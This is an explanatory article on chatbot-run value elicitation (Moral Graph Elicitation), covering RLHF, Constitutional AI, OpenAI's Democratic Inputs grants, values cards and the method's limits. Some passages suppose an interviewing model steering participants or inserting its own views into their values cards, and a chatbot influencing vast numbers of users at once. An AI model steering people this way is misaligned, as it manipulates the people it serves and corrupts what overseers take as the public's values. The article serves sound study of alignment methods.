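# Using chatbot interviews to collect people's values for AI alignment

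## Why collect people's values, and what a chatbot interviewer adds

Chatbot value elicitation is a way of asking members of the public how an AI system should behave. A language model presents one person at a time with a difficult situation, asks follow-up questions about the answer, and drafts a short statement of what that person seems to care about. The person accepts, corrects or rejects the statement. Researchers then combine the accepted statements from hundreds of people into a guide that developers could use to train a model. The method dates from 2023 and is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in ways people intend or would endorse. In its fullest trial, OpenAI's model GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans.

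### Who shapes a model's behaviour now

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing until it can predict the next fragment of a word well. This stage, called pre-training, does not aim to make the model follow instructions or be helpful. Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from later training, when developers bring in human judgement, either as ratings of answers or as written principles.

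Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicted those rankings, and then adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored highly. In the team's own evaluation, contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

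About 40 contractors supplied the judgement, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers chose them partly for how often their answers on a test task matched the researchers' own. The researchers also wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most comparisons went to a single rater, so for most of the data nobody knows whether a second rater would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the preferences of one specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and do not claim to have captured human values in general.

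It would be hard to check what the model learned from the ratings. The rankings covered some 33,000 prompts, and each records which answer a contractor preferred but not why. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Constitutional AI* that developers often keep such labels private. They argued that publishing them would help little, because nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels.

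Their alternative, developed at the AI company Anthropic, replaces many of the ratings with a short list of written principles called the constitution. First, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewrites. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers use these choices to train a scoring model, which does the same job as the reward model in RLHF. The experiment still used human ratings for helpfulness, but none for harmlessness.

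Anyone can read a list of about ten principles, which is a real gain. But somebody has to choose them, and Bai and colleagues admit in a footnote that they chose theirs in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research purposes, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the job. The list also doesn't show which principle decided a given answer, or how the model interpreted a word like "harmful". In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that when several vague principles could apply to the same answer, a constitution gives no way to tell which should come first.

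The objection fits the constitutions of 2022 and 2023 better than the current one. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a long document that explains the reasons behind its priorities and ranks the main ones in case they conflict. Its Claude models now use the document to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. There is therefore more to inspect than before, but authorship has changed less. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named people, several Claude models and "many other contributors" as authors, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. The document still mainly reflects the judgement of the company and the people it chose to consult.

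Klingefjord and colleagues use the term *alignment target* for what links people's judgements to a model's training. They define it as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, a formula that scores a model's behaviour and that training approximately optimises. A dataset of ranked answers can serve as a target, and so can a list of principles. The term makes it easier to ask whether a target is good (who contributed to it, whether an ordinary person can read it, whether it gives guidance in a particular case) before asking whether training makes a model follow it. Chatbot interviews are a way to build a target, but they cannot guarantee that a model will follow it, and Klingefjord and colleagues left training to later work.

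### Many thin answers or a few full ones

A questionnaire is the obvious way to collect the public's values for an alignment target. It can reach thousands of people cheaply, but the answers contain little detail. A respondent who ticks a box to say that a chatbot should discourage abortion hasn't explained why, or indicated whether she would want a frightened teenager to get the same reply. Adding a comment box helps less than one might hope. In the experience of Klingefjord and colleagues, people asked directly about their values usually answer with goals, norms, rules or slogans.

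A good interviewer can get past slogans, and so can a panel that spends a weekend debating its positions, but both methods take a lot of time. The median participant in the GPT-4 trial needed 15 minutes for the whole process. At that rate, interviewing 500 people would take one human interviewer roughly 125 hours, or three working weeks. Human interviews would be impractical at the scale of a national election. Klingefjord and colleagues see the same tradeoff in political institutions. Voting is easy to make inclusive but collects little detail, while court opinions are detailed but come from a small elite.

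A language model that asks follow-up questions is meant to ease the tradeoff between reach and depth. It can hold hundreds of conversations at once and, unlike a fixed form, respond to what a person has just typed. The trial used about 35,000 tokens (the word-fragments a model processes) per participant. Anthropic has since run 80,508 chatbot interviews in a single project, so reach no longer looks like the obstacle. Depth is harder to establish. The model chooses the questions and later writes the summary, and at either step it could introduce views that the person doesn't hold. A 15-minute conversation with it might also give people new reasons as easily as it brings out the ones they already had.

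### The procedure in six steps

Suppose a participant, Dana, who is fictional, drives a school bus and has a grown-up son.

1. Researchers choose a scenario, a situation in which it is unclear how a chatbot should respond. Dana picks one from the GPT-4 trial. A parent writes that a ten-year-old spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework, and asks how to make him behave.
2. Dana gives an opening answer. She types that the chatbot should tell the parent to take the computer away until the homework is finished.
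3. The interviewing model asks follow-up questions. Has she faced something like this herself, and what did she pay attention to at the time? Dana remembers that her son hated fractions until she let him double a pancake recipe. After that she kept an eye out for moments when he wanted to know something for his own sake.
4. The model drafts a statement of the value behind these answers, in a fixed format known as a values card. Dana's draft has the title "Room for curiosity" and lists things to look for, such as questions the child asks without prompting.
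5. Dana can accept the draft, edit it or reject it. She thinks it makes her sound soft and asks for a line about finishing what one starts. The model adds the line and she accepts.
6. The researchers combine Dana's card with everybody else's, and she helps. She reads short stories about a person who moves from one participant's value to another's, and judges whether that person became wiser. Software assembles many such judgements into a network, the moral graph, which records which values participants thought wiser in which situations.

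Dana began by proposing a punishment, confiscating the computer, and ended with a card that even a parent who dislikes punishments could endorse. The method's supporters would say the interview found the value behind her rule. A sceptic would say the question about her own past steered her away from confiscation, which she may well still favour. The main evidence against the sceptic is that Dana accepted the card, but a tired participant might accept a draft just to finish the interview.

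### Where the method came from

The method grew out of a grant programme that OpenAI's non-profit opened in May 2023. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Each team had to build a prototype, try it on at least 500 people and publish a report by 20 October. OpenAI did not intend the results to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 applications came from 113 countries, and a committee of employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten winners.

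One of the ten was Democratic Fine-Tuning, a project of the Meaning Alignment Institute. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* gives an unusual argument for involving the public. The team wanted models that would sometimes push back against their users, as a decent employee or soldier sometimes refuses an order. A model needs some authority to disobey its user, and they did not believe that millions of people would accept the authority of a small team at a laboratory. They also thought any constitution would be far too short to cover the range of personal, medical and workplace situations in which people would consult a model. They wanted a process as light and inclusive as voting and as morally thoughtful as a court.

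Other grant-winning teams collected opinions more directly, for instance by having participants spread voting tokens over a set of statements. In a talk, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), OpenAI product manager Teddy Lee said the Democratic Fine-Tuning team differed in wanting to look past people's positions on topics such as abortion and learn their deeper values and how they had arrived at them. The wider programme gives some support to that choice, because many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a collective process ought to reach values that are harder to change. This only helps if values change more slowly than opinions, which researchers could test by interviewing the same people again some months later.

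The 2024 paper by Klingefjord and colleagues presented the developed procedure, called Moral Graph Elicitation, and the trial on 500 people whom the team recruited to match the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The people who ran the trial had also designed the method. OpenAI's programme supported the work, and Lowe did most of his part while he was a researcher at OpenAI, where he had earlier co-led the RLHF project. Replication by outsiders is therefore more valuable than usual, though none of this makes the findings wrong.

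*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes another way to collect public input, a multi-stage process in which members of the public propose principles for a model and vote on one another's. OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team after the grants, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, the written rules for its models. The respondents largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. It now presents collective alignment as one of the feedback mechanisms for the Model Spec. Commenting on rules a company has already drafted gives the public a smaller role than the Democratic Fine-Tuning team intended, which was to start from the public's own values.

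### In what sense the method is deliberative

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team called their procedure a "massive, online deliberation process". In the launch post for the grants, OpenAI described deliberation as helping participants understand each other's views and reconsider their own. It also asked for processes that could run online at scale, but conceded that these might lose some of the benefits of meeting in person.

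Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation do some of this. Each reflects on a position with the help of the interviewing model, then sees other people's values and weighs them against one another. In questions after the trial, 70.3% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% that they had gained respect for the other participants. These are self-reports, and participants had encountered one another only through values cards and stories written by GPT-4.

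Participants do not talk to each other. Klingefjord and colleagues compare their mechanism to Wikipedia, where a large group works on one shared object, but Wikipedia's editors have talk pages where they can argue. When Dana reads a story about someone who outgrows the value she has just endorsed and adopts another, she can only answer yes, no or not sure. She cannot ask the person who holds the other value what they meant by it, and that person does not hear her objection.

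## Deciding what counts as a value

Dana's first message was about taking the computer away, which does not fit on a values card, so the interviewing model kept asking questions. In Moral Graph Elicitation, the model asks questions until it can fill in a card, so whoever defines the card also decides which of a participant's statements are kept.

Klingefjord and colleagues set three conditions for the parts of an alignment target. People must be able to understand the parts, and the parts must be clear enough to judge a model's behaviour by. If the model is to serve many people, there must also be a way to reconcile their contributions.

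### What an interviewer could collect

Preferences are the simplest thing to ask for, because a choice between two replies needs no interpretation. Most alignment researchers have settled for this, often without discussing it. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 influential papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. It is odd for a field to leave its central word undefined, even though the sampling method explains some of the result. The team found its papers by following citations to four well-known works, at least three of which are about training models on human preferences or feedback.

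Preferences, like the contractors' rankings in RLHF, don't include the reasons behind them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. The choice looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists have tried to refine preference data by excluding choices that people make under addiction, for example, or with poor information. But deciding which choices to exclude already requires a view of what is good for people. Pooling preferences can also hide differences between roles. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) uses the example of hospitals, where nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians on accurate diagnosis. An average of their ratings might suit neither profession.

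Rules are easier to check, since anyone can see whether a reply broke the rule "never recommend an abortion". But a bare rule doesn't show why a person holds it or where she would make an exception. Slogans are worse because they may not express a personal view at all. Edelman and colleagues observe that a phrase like "Family Values" can signal membership in a political tribe or stand for a worked-out position on child welfare, and the words alone don't show which.

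Single words such as "freedom" or "authenticity" attract wide agreement, mainly because each person can interpret them in their own way. In a talk on the method, Klingefjord said that his idea of freedom might be entirely different from a listener's, and that the word doesn't indicate when it applies.

Collective Constitutional AI uses the last of the usual options, statements that the public writes and votes on. Participants write the statements themselves, without an interpreter, which is an advantage over an interview, but the statements vary a lot in clarity. Klingefjord and colleagues quote "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice" among those that won broad support, and ask whether two people who vote for one of these have the same thing in mind. They chose their examples to make a point. Another statement on their list, that the AI should actively address and rectify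 historical injustices, is much clearer. It is also a claim about justice, a kind of claim that values cards handle badly.

### One word, several meanings

Some evidence now supports the complaint that people use the same words for different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should consistently behave. One researcher coded all the answers, which averaged 40 words, against a list of about 50 values adapted from a framework based on a psychological theory of basic human values. She marked each mention as a request, a rejection or something in between. A language model coded the same answers separately, and a second person coded a tenth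 of them.

Truthfulness was the most common value, requested by 49% of respondents. No other value reached 25%. Most people who wanted truthfulness only used words like "factual" or "accurate", but those who said more wanted different things. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them draw the conclusion. Others asked for reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group asked for claims that had been peer reviewed or fact-checked. Others wanted truths that were unpopular or politically incorrect. A chatbot that deferred to expert consensus would please the people who asked for experts, but the last group might see it as censored.

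People disagreed on some matters, such as whether a model should seem human. About 15% of respondents mentioned this, and of those who did, 57% were in favour and 33% against. Many also attached conditions that a choice between two replies can't record, such as wanting a behaviour only when the user requests it.

The percentages are rough. The two human coders reached a kappa of 0.49 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect), and the first coder had seen the language model's codes before she did her own full pass. The finding about truthfulness depends less on counting, since anyone can read the quoted answers and see that they differ. It is harder to tell whether the respondents disagree. In 40 words, someone who asks for sources may also want to hear all sides but not say so, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn against treating an omission as a rejection. A single follow-up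 question would have settled many of these cases, which is a good argument for interviewing people.

The researchers also fact-checked 50 of the PRISM participants' conversations with models. Twelve replies made factual claims, nine of those contained an error, and in two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. These numbers are tiny, but they show how training on people's choices could make a model less accurate, even though people say they want accuracy.

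### From a restaurant to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who described values as a kind of language for evaluating options, in which one course of action strikes a person as noble and another as drab. Following him, they first define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental.

They illustrate it with someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with a dear friend. She wants a place that is open and allows an intimate conversation. She cares about opening hours only because she can't eat at a closed restaurant. Intimacy counts as a value because it is part of what she cherishes in the friendship.

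An interviewer can work with this definition because people can describe choices they have made. It also relates values to preferences by treating values as some of the inputs to a choice and a preference as the output. Klingefjord and colleagues credit the philosopher Ruth Chang, among others, with showing how one could calculate a person's preferences from underlying criteria like these.

Taylor and Chang also explain how values fit together. Taylor writes of an "epistemic gain" when a new value corrects an error or omission in an old one. Chang describes how two conflicting values can give way to a more comprehensive one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to care about respect for the person she is talking to, which helps her see when to be blunt and when to hold back. Both ideas inform a later step of the method, in which participants judge which of two values is wiser.

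Two diners could still mean different things by "intimacy." To get more detail, Klingefjord and colleagues borrow from research on how people search through options, which treats a choice as a series of smaller decisions to keep or drop an option. They use the term *attentional policies* for the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. For the restaurant, these might be opening hours, price, tables set well apart, and waiters who let people linger.

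The next step keeps only attentional policies that are *constitutive*, meaning that the person considers attending to them part of living well. Opening hours drop out. Tables set apart and unhurried waiters probably stay, as signs of the intimacy she wants. Price could stay or drop out, because most diners treat it as a constraint, but someone brought up to despise waste may consider thrift part of a decent life. Klingefjord and colleagues admit in a footnote that the line between intrinsic and instrumental is a bit vague, and they don't try to defend it. The interviewing model has instructions to check which side a policy falls on, so the result depends on the participant's account of herself and the model's interpretation of it.

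In the final definition, a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a shared context of choice. A values card displays the set as a short list under a title and a one-sentence summary. Each item begins with the thing to look for, in capitals. Klingefjord said in his talk that the title and summary matter little, because the list is what shows whether two people share a value.

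Three of their sample cards would all pass for "honesty" in ordinary speech:

- **Epistemic Humility** includes doubts that come from the limits of one's methods, and the clarity of separating fact from speculation.
- **Honest Exchange** includes phrasings precise enough to prevent misunderstanding, and openings for the other person to share what she knows.
- **Embodied Authenticity** includes bodily sensations that show whether the speaker fully endorses what she is saying.

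If a user asked whether a herbal remedy would help her sleep, a chatbot that followed the first card would tell her how weak the evidence is. A chatbot that followed the second would make sure she didn't take "may help" as a recommendation, and would ask what she had already tried. The third card is little use to a chatbot, which has no bodily sensations to attend to. Klingefjord and colleagues ask people what they themselves would attend to, but concede that the best values for a language model may sometimes differ from those for a human.

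The cards do separate meanings that a single word covers. But none of the three includes a plain commitment not to lie, which many people would mention first if asked what honesty requires.

### The abortion question, four ways

In one scenario from the GPT-4 trial, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks the chatbot what she should do. Klingefjord and colleagues compare four kinds of guidance for the chatbot's reply, each in a left-wing and a right-wing version. Participants supplied the criteria in the last row.

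| Kind of guidance | Left-wing version | Right-wing version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Left-wing abortion policies | Right-wing abortion policies |
| Rules | "Pro-choice" | Follow the word of the religious leader |
| Broad values | Freedom, agency | Authority, tradition |
| Criteria used in choice | Encourage her to make her own choice without imposing another agenda; help her find actions that affirm her autonomy | Help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience; help her see her life through the eyes of someone older |

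Only the last row gives a chatbot much guidance on what to write. Most of the conflict also disappears in that row, because one reply could easily encourage the girl to make her own decision and suggest that she talk to an older person she trusts. This makes the definition attractive to anyone who hopes to build a shared guide from a divided public's values.

The right-hand column changes more than the left from top to bottom, though. A believer who follows a religious leader's word does so whether or not she finds it helpful, while the girl may accept or reject the perspective that wise older people offer. By the last row, authority has become closer to mentoring, and neither column still addresses whether abortion is wrong.

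### Duties, rights and claims about justice

Taylor's broad definition can include duties. "Would this break a promise?" is a criterion people use in choosing, and many of them don't treat it as a means to anything else. A devout person could also say that obeying God's commandments is part of living well. Duties become harder to include when the definition moves from the criteria people use to what they pay attention to.

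Dana, a school bus driver, stops at every railway crossing, even when no train is coming. She would be a worse driver if she judged each crossing on its merits, and the rule exists partly so that she doesn't have to. A list of things to look out for could include crossings, but it would omit the main point, which is that she must stop. Many moral prohibitions work the same way. For example, a person who believes she must never lie doesn't weigh truthfulness against other things she wants from a conversation.

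Duties are too common in moral thinking to leave out. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites experiments with moral dilemmas in which people's responses depended on both consequences and moral norms. It also cautions that people may not recall everything they value when they make a single judgement, especially if the setting demands little deliberation. A participant might talk about compassion for 15 minutes and never mention a firm prohibition they also hold.

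Rights and claims about justice raise a further problem because they concern how everyone should act. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it is meant to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, a definition that covers "Slavery is unjust." If a participant offers such a statement as a value, the interviewer asks about meaningful choices she has made in her own life. An abolitionist interviewed this way in 1840 might have ended up with a card about noticing people who suffer with nobody to speak for them. It would be a good card that a chatbot could use, but a slaveholder who thought himself kind could have endorsed it too, and it would no longer include the demand that he free his slaves.

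The interview loses something similar when a participant starts with "Abortion is murder". Someone who says this sincerely means that killing a fetus is a grave wrong, no matter who does it or how she feels about it. One participant in the trial opened with that claim and finished with a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users live by their own religious beliefs. She accepted the card only for fellow Christians. The card doesn't mention the fetus, so it leaves out the central part of what she had said.

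The researchers' measure of ideology has the same problem. They had a language model rate participants' opening answers, and its instructions listed "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" as a sign of ideological motivation. A participant's score would therefore rise for a considered conviction about how other people should behave, as it would for a borrowed slogan.

### Reasons behind a stance, and norms beside values

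Klingefjord and colleagues reply that a person's stance differs from the value that led her to it. Someone may favour organisations without bosses because she values hearing out people with little power, or because she values efficiency and thinks hierarchies waste effort. Or she may have picked up the view from her friends. A card records the reason, if there is one, which is more useful than the stance to a chatbot that has to advise a frightened girl. They also found that participants whose opening answers were more ideological were no less likely to feel that their values expressed what they cared about.

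This works well for organisations, where most people's stance is a means to something else, but less well for abortion. For many opponents, the belief that the fetus has a right to life does not rest on a deeper reason, so an interviewer who looks for one will find a different value. The survey result does not rule this out, because a participant can care about everything on her card and still hold a conviction that is missing from it. The question did not cover whether the process had left out anything important.

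In 2025, Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord, who wrote the original paper, gave a fuller reply. With a large group of academics, they argued for *thick models of value*. The name comes from a distinction in philosophy between thin words such as "bad", which only evaluate, and thick words such as "cruel", which also describe. A thick model of value is a structured way to represent values and norms that restricts what can count as a value or norm but leaves people free to decide which to hold. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they talk about.

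They describe four ways to restrict what counts as a value. One is to fix what values are about or what format they take, as values cards do. Another is to require that a value come from grappling with a moral problem in a real situation or practice. A third is to test whether a consideration remains beneficial from many standpoints, and a fourth is to accept a new value only if it improves on an older one. Moral Graph Elicitation combines several of these by fixing the format of values, asking about real choices, and comparing values with one another.

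Edelman and colleagues use "values" for what people care about and "norms" for shared rules or expectations. This distinction is the part of their work most relevant to duties and rights. They suggest separate tests for norms. One could ask whether the relevant community accepts a rule, whether a legitimate process produced it, or whether anyone could reasonably reject it. A right not to be killed could then enter the system as a norm instead of having to be written as a values card.

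This is a good answer in principle, but Moral Graph Elicitation has no card for norms, and Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The result would also depend heavily on the test used. In a slave state in 1840, the abolitionist's claim would have failed a test of community acceptance but passed one based on what the slaves could reasonably reject.

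A cruder remedy would be to add a line to the values card for anything the participant thinks nobody may do. This would at least keep her conviction visible, but it would also create more open conflict between cards, which the method's results depend on avoiding. Klingefjord and colleagues say the main reason they could build a coherent graph on topics like abortion is that many conflicts are illusory, because one of the supposed values is really something else, such as a slogan. Some of the agreement they found on abortion may therefore come from how they define a value.

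### Doubts about values as a target

Several papers from 2026 question whether AI should be aligned with people's values at all, however one defines them. Smart and colleagues criticize alignment researchers for ignoring what anthropologists and philosophers know about values, and for treating a problem that is also social as a technical one. They also worry that people will lose ways to contest the values built into AI as developers replace human annotators with language models. These criticisms apply less to chatbot interviews than to most methods, since the interviews consult people and let them reject the result, although a language model still writes the draft.

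A sincerely held value can also be unjust. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that human preferences are evidence for alignment but cannot be its final standard, since a discriminatory policy would not become just by being popular. The same argument applies to values cards. If all 500 participants sincerely endorsed their cards, the researchers would know what those people cared about but would still have to ask whether it was fair to everyone else.

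*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations rather than their flaws, goes further and proposes a fixed floor of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. No group's values may override this floor, but groups can differ above it. Values cards have no such floor, because the definition restricts a value's form but not its content. A man raised in a strict code of honour might regard never letting an insult pass as part of living well, and "OPPORTUNITIES to repay an insult" would fit the format. Moral Graph Elicitation relies on other participants to judge a different value wiser. If acting on his card meant breaking the law, a floor would exclude it more reliably. Somebody would still have to decide what honesty and accuracy require, and the PRISM answers suggest that people would interpret those words differently.

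*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) examines when misalignment arises rather than which values are correct. Drawing on economists' work on delegation, it argues that misalignment arises when an AI system has a badly specified objective, or when the system and the people it serves have different information. For an interviewer, this would make the theory of value somewhat less important and the participant's chance to catch mistakes more important. Dana can see that her draft makes her sound soft and ask for a change, but she is less likely to notice that the format had no place for a duty.

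## Choosing the scenario and running the interview

Before the first interview, researchers have to decide which situation to ask people about, whom to recruit and what instructions to give the interviewing model. These choices affect which values can appear on the finished values cards, although the cards don't record the choices themselves.

### Three messages to a chatbot

In the GPT-4 trial, participants chose one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. One came from the Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from the parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework. The third was about the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021: "Can you describe what weapons the Jan 6th rioters used?"

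A concrete message gives the participant a specific person to respond to. If researchers asked Dana whether chatbots should support parents' authority, she could say yes without thinking further. The homework message makes her picture a particular boy and reminds her of her own son, and the interviewer will need that memory later.

The researchers deliberately chose divisive messages because they hoped to show that people who disagree about abortion can still agree on what a chatbot should consider when someone asks about it. They could not have tested this with an uncontroversial question, such as how to cook pasta. People often answer divisive messages with slogans, though, so the interviewer has to spend its first few questions getting past them. The wording can also favor one side. A participant who thinks of the January 6 crowd as protesters may object to "rioters" before she has considered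 what the chatbot should do.

All three messages open a conversation with one private person. Klingefjord and colleagues define a scenario more broadly, so it could also be a point well into a long chat or a request from other software, but the trial included neither. It also had no scenario in which a model acts on someone's behalf, for example by sending emails or spending money. Whoever writes the list of scenarios decides which parts of a model's behaviour the public gets a say in.

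A small set of scenarios would matter less if values carried over from one scenario to another. To test this, the researchers showed participants cards from all three scenarios and asked which would be wise to apply in the one they had picked. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the times they saw one, and cards from the other scenarios 38.3% of the time. These figures may overstate how well values transfer, because the software had picked the six cards each person saw partly for their similarity to that person's own value. A card about helping someone think for herself could suit both a pregnant girl and a worried parent, but it might be little use to a model that has found evidence of fraud in a company's accounts and has to decide whom to tell.

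### "What would you do?" or "What should the model consider?"

The trial asked people what ChatGPT should consider in its response. Asking what the chatbot should reply mostly collects positions, such as "tell her not to do it". The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's first report on the trial, explains that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but agree much more on the slightly more abstract question of what it should consider. Some of this extra agreement is superficial, because two people can both want the chatbot to consider the girl's faith and her health, and still disagree completely about which matters more.

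After the opening, the interview turns to the participant's own life. In the one full transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, GPT-4 asks a Christian participant about hard decisions in which her faith guided her. It then writes a card that begins "ChatGPT should help the user". It does not first ask her whether what guided her would also be right for a chatbot.

Often it would be, but Klingefjord and colleagues give therapy as a case where an AI system's ideal role may differ from a human's. Dana's value has a similar problem, because she could see her son's face when something made him curious, while a chatbot has only his parent's account of him.

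The number of people a chatbot talks to also matters. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that a conversational agent may be talking to hundreds of millions of people, which no human has ever done. If a chatbot gently encouraged girls to keep a pregnancy, as an aunt might encourage her niece, it would influence every girl who asked instead of just one.

Asking only about the chatbot would avoid this mismatch, but people have no experience of being a chatbot and would probably answer with opinions about technology. It might be better to keep the personal questions and then ask Dana at the end, "Would you want a chatbot to look for the same things, given that it can't see the child and advises huge numbers of parents?"

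### Recruiting people who will type for 15 minutes

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies, and balanced the sample by age, sex and political affiliation. Balancing usually works by quota. If a tenth of American adults were men over 65, a sample of 500 would need 50 of them, and the recruiter would stop admitting them after the fiftieth.

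Quotas balance a sample only on the characteristics they cover. The trial's quotas did not cover religion, even though one scenario was about a Christian considering an abortion. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025), which describes a general-purpose AI interviewer, matched one of its American samples on income and ethnicity as well. Letting participants choose their scenario can also leave the sample for each scenario unbalanced, even when the overall sample is balanced. If conservatives mostly chose abortion and liberals mostly chose January 6, neither scenario's interviews would represent the country.

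On the other hand, letting people choose attracts those with relevant experience. The researchers later found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Recruiting such people separately is a more dependable way to include them. Anthropic (2025) did this for a study of how people use AI at work, adding 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs to a general sample of 1,000. It also required everyone to have a main job other than online piecework.

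Typing answers for fifteen minutes takes effort. The woman in the published transcript answered seven times before GPT-4 drafted her values card. She wrote about 230 words, some of them about a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. That is a lot to tell a chatbot, and typing it takes longer on a phone or in a second language. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of the 500 participants reached a values card, so about 15 did not. If most of those 15 found writing difficult, the method missed the values of people whom a tick-box survey would have included.

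### Answers written by another chatbot

People who take paid online studies earn more per hour if they finish quickly, and a chatbot can write a thoughtful paragraph about abortion in seconds, so some participants may paste in a chatbot's answers. This would do more harm here than in most surveys, because developers could end up training a new model on an older model's values while believing they came from the public.

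Klingefjord and colleagues expected values to be somewhat hard to fake because, they argue, only someone who regularly lives by a value learns what it leads a person to notice. This is a reasonable defence against a participant who repeats a campaign speech, but it doesn't work against one who pastes in a chatbot's answers, since GPT-4 wrote the trial's cards and could just as easily have invented the anecdotes behind them. The researchers left attacks by sophisticated bad actors to later work and don't report checking for pasted answers, so the size of the problem in the trial is unknown.

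An interview gives researchers more ways than a form does to check whether participants wrote their own answers. The web page can record when someone pastes text and how long each reply takes. A polished 80-word answer that arrives ten seconds after the question is worth checking. The interviewer can also ask about an odd detail from earlier in the conversation. A participant who pasted a chatbot's answer without reading it may not remember the detail, although she could paste the follow-up question into the chatbot too.

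None of these checks would catch a software agent that controls the browser and types at human speed. Spoken interviews, which Geiecke and Jaravel have also tried, make pasting harder but exclude people who can't talk aloud where they are. Geiecke and Jaravel count the words people write as one sign of a rich interview, but length is a poor guide because a pasted answer would score very well.

Programs that classify text as human or machine-written sometimes mistake one for the other, so it is safer to use them to flag an interview than to reject it. Researchers can also ask participants at the end whether they used a chatbot, and promise to pay them regardless of their answer. It would help to set the rule for excluding interviews before reading any, then publish the results with and without the excluded interviews.

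### Four ways to get from a rule to a value

The interviewing model receives written instructions, called a prompt, before the conversation starts. In the trial, the prompt gave GPT-4 four strategies for finding out what a participant pays attention to. Suppose a participant says the chatbot should tell the girl to "talk to the local religious leader". The Meaning Alignment Institute uses this as an example of a rule with a value behind it. The sample questions below are invented.

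| Strategy | When the chatbot uses it | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Usually at the start | "When you have a hard decision to make, what do you look for in a person you might talk to?" |
| The underlying good | After a slogan or a rule | "What good could come of her talking to her religious leader?" |
| Personal history | If the participant can't answer | "Have you ever taken a hard decision to someone like that? What did you notice about the way they helped?" |
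| Role models | If she can't think of a story | "Whom do you admire for the way they help people decide? What would they pay attention to here?" |

The participant might reply that her own pastor has seen many families through bad times and would be honest with the girl. GPT-4 could then write a card about wise mentors, real people who know life and can advise the girl well. The Meaning Alignment Institute rightly qualifies this interpretation with a "maybe", since someone else might give the same rule because she expects the pastor to forbid the abortion or believes that only clergy can hear a confession.

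One more question would help tell these apart: "Would it be just as good if she talked to a wise grandmother?" If the answer is yes, the card about mentors is probably right. If not, the participant cares about something that only a religious leader can provide, and the card should include it.

The team planned to handle ugly statements in much the same way. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* says that if a participant offers "white supremacy" as a value, the chatbot should look for a motive others can relate to, such as "protecting my community". He may well agree that he cares about this. But almost anyone could accept such a card, and it no longer shows whom he wants to protect his community from.

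GPT-4 did not always follow the usual order. In the published transcript, it uses its first follow-up to ask for a personal story, and the participant replies with a commandment. When GPT-4 then asks for a time when her faith guided a difficult decision, she describes the pregnancy scare. Her second answer supports having several ways to ask for the same thing.

### Checking that the value is more than a means

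Once GPT-4 has a list of things the participant pays attention to, it is instructed to check that they matter to her in themselves. For the card about mentors, it could ask, "If the girl could get equally good advice from a book, would anything be missing?" If the participant thinks the book would do just as well, she values good decisions and sees mentors only as a way to reach them. If she says the girl shouldn't have to face this alone, that is a reason to keep mentors on the card.

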